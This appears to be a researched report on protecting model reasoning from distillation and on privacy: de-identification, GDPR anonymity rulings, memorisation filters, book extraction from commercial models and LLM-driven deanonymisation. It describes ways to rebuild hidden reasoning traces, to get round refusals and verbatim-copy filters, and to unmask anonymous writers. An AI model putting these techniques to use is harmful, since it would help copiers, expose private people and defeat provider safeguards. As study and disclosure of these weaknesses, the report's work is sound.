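A provider can hinder copying by rounding the probabilities a model outputs, but it cannot round text. A student model learns from the same text that users of a language model pay for. To make that text less useful for copying, the provider has to reword it, add mistakes or leave something out, and any of these changes may also affect honest users.

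Suppose a user asks for the original price of a coat that costs £60 after a 20% discount. The provider could show any of these versions of the model's work:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | Adding 20% to 60 gives 72. But 20% off 72 is 57.60, so that's wrong. 60 is 80% of the price, and 60 / 0.8 = 75. |
| Paraphrase | 72 looks right at first, but taking a fifth off it leaves 57.60. Four fifths of the price is 60, so the price is 75. |
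| Summary | I worked out what share of the price was left and divided by it. |
| Answer only | £75 |

A student model can learn a method as easily from a paraphrase of the reasoning as from the original. A summary leaves out the arithmetic and false starts, which show how to check a result, and a bare answer leaves out the method altogether. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all show a summary of the reasoning and the complete final answer (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

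### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both the figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it allegedly wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
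| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

The total averages about 700 exchanges per account. A busy developer could send as many, so a per-account limit would probably have caught few of the copiers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies used resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Repetition revealed the copying, because similar requests arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

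Some of DeepSeek's alleged methods would have worked no matter how well Anthropic hid Claude's reasoning. One was to have Claude write out the reasoning it imagined behind a finished answer, which produced new training text without exposing the original trace. Another was to have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A student model can learn from the grades alone, and the provider cannot prevent this by paraphrasing them.

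Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check these records, and Anthropic used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek rebutted allegations that it had trained on American models' outputs, but it did so in 2025, before Anthropic published these figures. In September 2026 US authorities issued their own warning, which 日本時事新聞 says concerned six Chinese AI companies.

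日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now closes several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week for copying. Since 20 November, OpenAI has also required resellers of direct access to its models to get approval first.

### Paraphrases, mistakes and missing steps

The simplest defences edit an answer after the model has written it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of such edits. Jiang applied each one to a teacher model's answers to 10,000 questions, trained a smaller student model on each edited set, and tested the students on maths, coding and conversation. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang also applied each edit to the teacher's own test answers, to measure what honest users would lose.

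| Edit | Student's maths score | Maths score of the answers users get | Student's coding score | Coding score of the answers users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% | 91.5% | 98.8% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 60.0% | 93.9% | 97.6% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 12.6% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

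Most of the edits harmed users more than the student. Paraphrasing broke some of the code users would have received, but the student coded almost as well as before. Wrong answers lowered maths scores by 18 points for users and by about one point for the student. A user needs the answer to one particular question, whereas a student learns from thousands of answers and can tolerate errors in some of them. The wrong answers did lower the student's conversation score slightly, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten. Jiang's attacker trained on every answer without checking it, but a more careful one could check the maths, run the code and discard whatever was wrong.

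Jiang expresses the trade-off as two ratios. The first is the student's score with the defence divided by its score without it, which measures how much ability is still copied. The second is the share of its score that the teacher loses under the defence, which measures how much worse the output is for users. For maths with the working removed, the ratios are 31.4 / 67.8 = 0.46 and 1 − 12.6 / 78.4 = 0.84. None of the nine edits made both ratios low.

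The 0.84 is probably too pessimistic for the systems that providers run. Deleting the reasoning from a finished solution should leave the final answer intact, so about 78% of the answers users receive should still be correct. The fall to 12.6% suggests that the edit often damaged the answer too. If so, the student model was trained on damaged answers, and its low score is weaker evidence that missing reasoning prevents copying. Commercial providers let the model reason in full and then hide the trace, which doesn't change the answer's accuracy.

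Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the same student model's maths score at 71.2% before any extra training, higher than the 67.8% it reached after learning from Jiang's unedited answers. The two tests may differ in their details, but the teacher had apparently taught this student little maths, so editing the answers could remove little of what it learned. The case against paraphrasing therefore rests less on these scores than on the argument that a paraphrase that keeps every step useful to a reader also keeps every step useful to a student.

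### Choosing words that teach badly

Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how a model selects tokens as it generates text. At most points in a sentence, several next tokens would be acceptable, and the method favours those that would make a student model worse if it were trained on them.

Let p_T(x) be the teacher's probability for the next token x, given the text so far. The provider chooses x with a new probability

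p(x) ∝ p_T(x)^(1/τ) · exp(λΔ(x)),

where ∝ means that the provider rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how random the text is, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Δ(x) estimates how much harm the token would do to a student.

To define that harm, let θ be the student's weights and ℓ(θ) its error on some set of problems, such as maths questions. Training on x moves the weights in the direction that makes x more likely, which is the gradient ∇log p_θ(x). The error rises fastest in the direction ∇ℓ(θ). The harm is the product of the two:

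Δ(x) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p_θ(x).

This is positive when learning to write x also pushes the error up.

The provider does not have the attacker's student, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, and assumes that text harmful to the proxy will harm other students too. Computing a gradient for every possible token would be slow. The provider can instead make a second copy of the proxy and shift its weights by a small amount ε in the direction that increases its errors, giving θ′ = θ + ε∇ℓ(θ). Then

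Δ(x) ≈ [log p_θ′(x) − log p_θ(x)] / ε.

A token gets a high harm score if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. The example below uses τ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Harm score Δ | Probability × exp(0.5Δ) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hence" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| "so" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.659 | 0.54 |
| "then" | 0.10 | −1 | 0.061 | 0.05 |

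The sentence still reads well with "so" in place of "hence". But a larger λ eventually makes the teacher produce words that damage its reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They consider even the 10% loss too large for a commercial product.

Later methods try to reduce this drawback. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student as the text is written, which favours words that are likely under both models. Such text contains less that is new to the student. The method needs no gradients, so it takes much less computation than the alternatives, and it preserves better reasoning. The paper also tests students that adapt by giving more weight to the most useful examples. Against the leading defences,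 these students recovered much more ability than the usual tests had suggested.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrite the finished trace to make it poor training material and to add a watermark, a hidden pattern that the provider can later look for in a suspected copy. A watermark does not prevent copying but may help to prove it. Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a watermark would survive in a student trained on reconstructed reasoning.

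If a provider preserved quality by keeping the probability of every possible answer unchanged, and chose each answer independently, the answers an attacker collected would be statistically identical to unprotected ones. A student model trained on them would learn just as much. Any protection would have to come from links between the answers to different questions, such as a secret rule that makes the whole collection less varied than it looks.

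A provider could instead send the damaging text only to accounts it suspects of copying. Most honest users would be unaffected, but any who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. An attacker could also detect the treatment by sending the same questions from several accounts and comparing the quality of the replies.

### Rebuilding hidden reasoning

Withholding the trace protects it only if an attacker can't write an equally useful one. In the coat example, anyone who knows the question, the summary and the answer can easily fill in the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to fill in the reasoning for harder problems. They used openly available reasoning traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, paired with summaries that imitated a commercial model's style. Given a question x, an answer y and a summary b, the model learned to produce the trace t by minimising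 −log p(t | x, y, b).

The researchers then applied it to 10,000 answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173, and trained two student models on the reconstructed traces. The table shows the student models' scores on the competition problems in MATH500.

| What the student trained on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 42.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% |
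| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| Traces rebuilt from the answers alone | 47.2% | 71.8% |
| Traces rebuilt from the summaries and answers | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% |

Training on the rebuilt traces raised the Llama student's score by about 10 points, to 52.4%. Training on the summaries and answers alone lowered it to 16.4%, which accounts for most of the gap between the two results. An attacker would have done better to train this student on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which were free to use and required no copying from OpenAI.

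It is also unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5.4 mini. The reconstruction model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so it may have passed some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on to the students. A second experiment took the traces from a much weaker model, with 1.5 billion weights. On JEEBench, a harder set of science and maths questions, the Qwen student scored 19.7% after training on the weak model's own traces. It scored 31.6% when a reconstruction model trained on those traces was used to rebuild the reasoning behind GPT-5.4 mini's answers. The 12-point difference is good evidence that GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries contributed something, although the student already scored 28.3% before any of this training.

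Rebuilt traces can teach a student model without matching the originals. Zhang and colleagues could compare the two directly for DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning. With the weak source, the rebuilt traces averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for the real ones, and shared only about half their words. In some tests, the rebuilt traces taught students slightly better than the real ones. The researchers think this is because real traces contain dead ends, like the £72 in the coat example, while a model that already knows the answer can reason directly to it.

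The rebuilt traces brought almost no benefit on programming problems. The Llama student's score fell from 13.1% to 10.0%, and DeepSeek-R1's real traces did no better, at 9.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the traces' mathematical style did not suit the coding test.

### Practice after copying

Zhang and colleagues tested their students immediately after copying, but an AI company would probably train its model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and its successful attempts are made more likely. Javaheri and colleagues compared copying, reinforcement learning, and copying followed by reinforcement learning on three sets of maths problems. The table gives average scores.

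| Student | Untrained | Copying only | Reinforcement learning only | Copying, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

Copying prepares a student for reinforcement learning by widening the range of solutions it tries. Training on a teacher's text minimises

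Σ p_T(x) log(p_T(x) / p_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each. This penalty is large if the teacher often writes something that the student almost never would. The student therefore learns to attempt all of the teacher's methods, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning then selects the attempts that work.

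Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, but they can be rare. A student model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training can then make the successful approach more common. A defence may therefore achieve very little if it leaves the copied student unreliable but occasionally right.

Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern with antidistillation sampling. Immediately after copying, the Qwen student trained on protected text performed worse than one trained on normal text. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the low and mild protection strengths. It remained at the highest strength, but at that setting the teacher had lost 86% of its accuracy, so no provider could have sold its answers.

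This student was a poor choice for testing how much damage lasts. Even without any defence, copying raised its final score only from 40.3%, with reinforcement learning alone, to 41.6%, so the defence had little benefit to remove. The experiment shows that practice can repair a student that has learned from bad text, but it is weaker evidence about students that depend heavily on copying.

The test of summaries is more convincing because it used the Llama student, which gained six points from copying. A small language model with no special training for the task expanded the summaries into full traces. Right after copying, the student trained on these expanded traces did worse than one trained on the originals, but after reinforcement learning the two did about equally well on the harder problems.

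Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also obtained the real traces for the Claude and GPT models, using the weakness in encrypted reasoning that the providers have since fixed, and again found little difference. They had no real traces for Gemini because Google had already fixed the weakness.

The students that received reinforcement learning after copying all had three billion weights or fewer, and every test was in maths, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to conversation or creative writing, which have no single right answer. A defence that degrades a student's style might therefore last longer than one that degrades its maths, but these experiments did not test that.

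### OpenAI's conflicting result

In November 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment with contrary results. According to 日本時事新聞, the company had one of its Astra-class models work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the full reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that users see. OpenAI gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test.

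| Test | Reasoning allowed | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | About 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

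After reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces was still well ahead when allowed to reason at length. OpenAI concluded that protecting the exact traces limits how much ability a copier can gain, and said it would repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

The two teams tested different attacks. OpenAI's student model learned directly from summaries, while those of Javaheri and colleagues learned from traces that another model had rebuilt from summaries. Rebuilding the traces can greatly improve the student's performance. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen student scored 19.8% on MATH500 after training on plain summaries and answers, and 76.0% after training on traces rebuilt from them. OpenAI's result therefore shows that full traces are better training material than plain summaries, but not that they are better than traces an attacker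 could rebuild from summaries.

The amount of reinforcement learning might also matter, since OpenAI used only a little. With that training, the gap between its students shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench, which suggests that more practice doesn't always narrow the gap. Neither team varied the amount of reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether longer training would have closed the gap between OpenAI's students.

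The tasks differ most in how much reasoning they require. Javaheri and colleagues allowed at most 2,048 tokens per answer in their tests, which was enough for their maths problems. When OpenAI restricted its students to about 16,000 tokens on ExploitBench, the student trained on summaries also did better. A student that has learned from long traces may run out of tokens before it answers. Full traces may therefore be most valuable for long tasks with many failed attempts, where a summary leaves out far more than in a short calculation. Another model can easily restore a missing line of algebra, but it may not be able to guess which of 50 attempts to exploit a program failed, and why.

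The effect of model size is harder to assess. OpenAI's teacher was far more capable than those in the academic experiments, which would make its reasoning harder for a weak model to reconstruct, but a well-funded attacker could use a stronger model. The missing reconstruction step and the length of the tasks explain the conflict better than model size or the amount of practice. Training a student on reconstructed traces for the same cybersecurity tasks would test this explanation.

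### What users lose when reasoning is hidden

OpenAI's experiment supports one argument for hiding reasoning: full traces can pass on dangerous skills. The original model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a copy may have the ability without the refusals. Traces can also contain hazardous details, like the car-theft methods that Claude Opus 4.8 left out of its answer. Showing summaries instead of full traces can also hide passwords and other private details.

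Hiding a model's reasoning trace prevents users from checking how the model reached its answer. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and the trace shows that it marked one down because of her address. A summary might mention only experience and qualifications, which would make the ranking look reasonable. The applicant, the company and outside researchers could not find the problem from what the provider shows them.

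The early warning that O'Shei values is most serious to lose with unsupervised software agents, because there may be nobody to stop them before they do something destructive. O'Shei concedes that a trace is not always reliable. A model may write a tidy justification that leaves out what influenced it, so reading the trace can reveal some problems but cannot prove that there are none. Providers can still monitor the full traces, but their customers then have to trust them to look for the right things and report what they find.

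Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding a model's reasoning makes the model less transparent without preventing copying. Their results support this for school and competition maths, where other models can rebuild the missing steps. OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt it for long cybersecurity tasks. The argument about hazardous content does not depend on this dispute, because the original reasoning may include details that no public model could supply in a reconstruction.

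Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider can withhold enough from every answer to stop copying. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, and so does someone training a rival model to write proofs. The researchers find it more promising to restrict particular subjects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that keep it from answering cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy its cybersecurity abilities. The restriction also turns away legitimate security researchers, but it doesn't affect other users' answers.

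A provider could also show full traces only to customers and researchers whose identities it has verified. This would restore much of the lost transparency, but copiers would have a strong incentive to pose as researchers. In its February report, Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

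## Removing identities from training data and answers

De-identification is meant to remove identities from text while keeping the text useful. When applied to a medical note, it protects the patient only if nobody can recognise them from the rest of the note. By contrast, providers paraphrase and summarise a model's text to make it less useful to a rival.

### A medical note without the name

A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or passport number, identifies one person by itself. Indirect identifiers, such as age, job and home town, each apply to many people, but a combination of them may fit only one. The table shows four versions of an invented note.

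| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller, 63, the only vet on Norra, broke her wrist on 3 June when a horse kicked her. She takes medication for HIV. |
| Redacted | [NAME], 63, the only vet on Norra, broke her wrist on 3 June when a horse kicked her. She takes medication for HIV. |
| Pseudonymised | Patient 4417, 63, the only vet on Norra, broke her wrist on 3 June when a horse kicked her. She takes medication for HIV. |
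| Generalised | A patient in her sixties broke her wrist at work. She takes medication for a long-term condition. |

Redaction deletes the patient's name, while pseudonymisation replaces it with a code that the hospital can reverse using a list it keeps elsewhere. Keller's neighbours would still recognise her in either version of the record and learn that she has HIV, because they know she is the island's only vet and may have heard about the horse.

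Anonymisation sets a higher standard, which requires that nobody can identify the patient by any reasonable means. The generalised note comes close because it fits thousands of people, but a researcher studying whether HIV drugs weaken bones could no longer use it.

Very few indirect identifiers are needed to identify a person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Roughly 40,000 US postcodes, 29,000 possible birth dates and two sexes make more than two billion combinations for about 330 million people, so most people have a combination that nobody else shares.

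If Keller has the same pseudonym, Patient 4417, in all ten of her notes, a doctor can follow her treatment, but a stranger can also combine clues from all ten to identify her. Using a new pseudonym for each note prevents this but makes the notes useless for studying how patients fare over time.

### When a model counts as anonymous in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, including pseudonymised data, but not anonymous information. A model trained on personal data might count as either. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed the question in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024).

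The opinion sets a two-part test. For every person whose data went into training, the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time, available technology and any other information that could help identify someone. A model that imitates a particular person's voice can't pass the test, because its purpose is to reproduce that person's data.

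A low average rate of leakage is not enough, because the test for anonymity protects each individual. A filter on the model's answers helps against leakage through queries, but the EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, who can run it without the filter. Surviving a set of known attacks doesn't prove anonymity either, because it is evidence only about those attacks.

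On 4 September 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people.

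The court held that a comment expressing a personal opinion relates to the person who wrote it. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* reports that whether the coded comments were also personal data for a recipient depended on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient could reasonably identify who wrote them. This did not release the SRB from its duty to tell people who would receive their data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court judged this duty from the SRB's viewpoint when it collected the data.

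The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines the key terms identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. If a hospital sends coded notes to an AI developer, the notes are therefore still personal data for the hospital but might not be for the developer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR, under which information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can.

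Under this approach, the legal status of a text depends on what its recipient can do. If a coded note describes someone as the only vet on an island, a developer that could not have identified that person in 2020 may be able to now, using a language model that can search the web. A developer that relies on the ruling would have to reassess its data as its tools improve.

### Finding and replacing the details

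A developer can remove identities from the training data, from the model's answers, or from the logs of past conversations. Cleaning the training data gives the most protection, because the model can't memorise a name that isn't in its training data. Cleaning the answers leaves any memorised name in the weights, where someone with the model file may still find it. Cleaning the logs protects users if the logs later leak or if the provider trains its next model on them.

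The usual tool for removing identities is a tagger, a small model that labels each word as part of a name, a place, a date or none of these. Software then replaces the labelled words with placeholders or invented substitutes. Fixed patterns catch email addresses and phone numbers. A tagger may miss an unusual name, or it may label "Parkinson's" in "Parkinson's disease" as a person's name, so that the software removes the diagnosis. Small error rates matter at the scale of training data, because a tagger that finds 99% of a million names leaves 10,000 behind.

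A language model can also recognise indirect identifiers, such as "the only vet on Norra", and rewrite them. This takes more computation and can introduce factual errors. If an outside company runs the model, that company sees the original text.

Software that removes names from answers needs a rule for which names the user may see. Removing every name would take Shakespeare's out of an answer about who wrote *Hamlet*. A rule that exempts public figures has to distinguish them from private people who may share their names. Sensitive data can also remain in logs and embeddings. Encrypted reasoning blocks in published logs held passwords that their owners could not remove because they could not see them, and companies that delete text but keep its embeddings may wrongly assume that the embeddings are anonymous.

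In 2023, Nils Lukas and colleagues tested scrubbing, the removal of personal details from training data. They trained versions of GPT-2 on court cases, emails and health-related reviews, then tried to recover personal details from the models. Scrubbing reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them, because the software that tags personal details misses some, and removing more makes the text less useful for training. Their attacks found up to ten times as many personal details as earlier attacks, so tests using the earlier ones had understated the risk.

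### Removing one person's data can expose another's

A person may ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. The most thorough response is to delete the records and retrain the model without them. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that this can harm people who made no such request.

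Researchers further trained GPT-2 XL, an openly available model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, once each. They gave it 25,000 prompts of ordinary web text and recorded every address it reproduced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data and repeated the training from the same starting point. The new model reproduced addresses that the old one had not. The researchers had to repeat the cycle several times before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

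Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because training is partly random, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses were already unusually predictable for the original model, which suggests that they were close to being memorised from the start.

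Adding training data can also expose people. A model trained on half of the email addresses revealed 57 under one method of sampling its output, while a model trained on all of them revealed 283. Some of the increase came from addresses in both training sets, and for one group the number revealed rose about 7.5 times. Similar names seem to cause part of the effect. An address such as john.mccarthy@gmail.com could become extractable after the model trained on text about other people called John. The researchers examined 177 addresses that became extractable some time after the model trained on them. When they removed the later text with overlapping names and retrained the model, all but ten of these addresses stopped appearing.

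The study used models that are small by current standards and covered only email addresses, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a commercial model. But a company that honours a deletion request can't assume that everyone else's risk stays the same. It should test the new model for leaks of all the remaining data.

### Filters for memorised passages

A provider can also compare each answer with the training data and block any long match. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence found in the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different one.

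Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every token would be far too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a sequence stored in it but occasionally flags one that isn't there. Storing only sequences that occurred more than once took 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte dataset, whereas storing every sequence of ten tokens would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The smaller table is suitable for protecting copyright, because models mostly memorise repeated text, but less suitable for protecting privacy, because Borkar and colleagues recovered email addresses that had appeared only once.

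A more basic weakness of exact matching is that it misses near copies. If a filter blocks any run of ten words from the training data, a copy that changes every tenth word passes with 90% of the words intact. The model can produce such a copy even without an attacker. When the filter blocks "and", the model may output "&" as the next most likely choice, then continue with the memorised passage.

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues found that the filter stopped a famous piece of code from a video game but let it through when the variable names were in French. *SCOPE* (2025) warns that paraphrases and small edits can get past such blocklists.

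Near-copies are common enough to change estimates of how much a model leaks. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculated the chance that a model continues a passage z with its true ending. If the passage has n tokens and the model receives the first a of them, the chance of an exact copy is

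p = Pr(z_{a+1} | z₁…z_a) × Pr(z_{a+2} | z₁…z_{a+1}) × … × Pr(z_n | z₁…z_{n−1}).

The chance of a near-copy is the sum of the model's chances of producing each ending within a few edits of the true one. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an older open model had a 14.3% chance of reproducing the exact ending. Two slightly different endings had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of a near-copy was at least 35.8%.

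The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it. By that standard, the open model OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly and at least 2.57% nearly exactly. Some passages in their experiments had no chance of being reproduced exactly but a chance above 85% of being reproduced nearly exactly, so a filter that blocks only exact copies would never block them.

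A filter that blocks near-copies of a passage has to measure similarity, because there are too many near-copies to list in advance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Someone has to decide how similar is too similar, and a strict threshold would block standard legal clauses, common code and legitimate quotations.

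### Books recovered from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. It counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched a book almost exactly and in the right order. The table gives its results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
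|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to overcome refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two models complied with a direct request. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most of the books tested were chosen because an open model was known to have memorised them, yet most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of one other copyrighted novel, *1984*. A novel published after the models' training yielded nothing, as expected if the method detects memorised text.

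GPT-4.1's low figure is partly due to its refusals. It refused to continue after the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text by starting again at later chapters. The weights therefore held text that the safeguards kept out of the answers. This is why the EDPB treats direct access to a model separately.

A second study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), made a larger claim on weaker evidence. It fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books, then tested them on others. It reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book, and single passages of more than 460 words.

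In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper accepts that the study recovered long passages but rejects its percentages for how much of each book was recovered. The study counted any match of five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37 to rule out coincidence. Its prompts included detailed summaries of the target passages, so a model could produce short matches by rearranging words from the prompt. The study also pooled matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, it reported recovering 20% to 51% of the book, yet no passage was longer than 20 words when each attempt was compared with its own excerpt.

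The study's own comparison supports this criticism. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on invented stories, which should have revealed little. Cooper argues that the study needed a test on books published after the models' training, like the one Ahmed and colleagues ran. Without it, the headline percentages cannot show how much the models memorised. The long passages do show, however, that further training can bring out memorised text.

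Removing the author's name from 6,000 words of a novel would not hide who wrote them, because a reader can trace the text with a single search. Personal writing is harder to trace because there may be no published copy, but it can contain clues that lead to other writing by the same person.

### Finding the author of an unsigned text

Writers can sometimes be identified from leaked text even after their names are removed, though some people argue that such text does little harm. In practice, anonymous writers have relied on the effort it takes to find them. A detective could identify someone by reading years of their posts, but nobody would do that for thousands of strangers.

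Lermen and colleagues automated this work using models available in late 2025. They began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed the names, links and usernames from a description of each user. An AI agent with web access then correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

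The researchers also ran larger tests against fixed lists of candidates. Their system summarised each person's writing, used embeddings to find similar profiles, and used a language model to compare the most promising ones. It could decline to answer when its confidence was low. Recall is the share of people it correctly identified, and precision is the share of its answers that were right. Requiring higher precision lowers recall because the system declines to answer more often.

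| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, main test | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, test of list size | About 89,000 | 55.2% | 33.0% |
| Film discussions in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

An older method, designed to match film ratings, identified 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at both 90% and 99% precision. The results of the two LinkedIn tests are close at 90% precision but differ by 12 points at 99%. At 99%, about 445 correct answers allow only four or five wrong ones, so a couple of confident mistakes can change the result considerably, and the lower figure is safer to rely on.

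Increasing the list from 1,000 candidates to 89,000 reduced recall at 90% precision only from 68.3% to 55.2%. The amount of writing mattered more. Among the Reddit users, the system found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. In another test, it linked Reddit users' older comments to comments written at least a year later, and found about a third of the users among 10,000 candidates at 99% precision.

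Most of these tests were easier than a real search, because the right person was always on the list. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 anonymous accounts, and only 100 of their owners are on the list. A system that correctly identifies half of those 100 but also wrongly names 1% of the other 9,900 will give 50 right answers and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 34%. Lermen and colleagues estimated that a stricter threshold could keep precision at 90% even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but with recall of about 9%.

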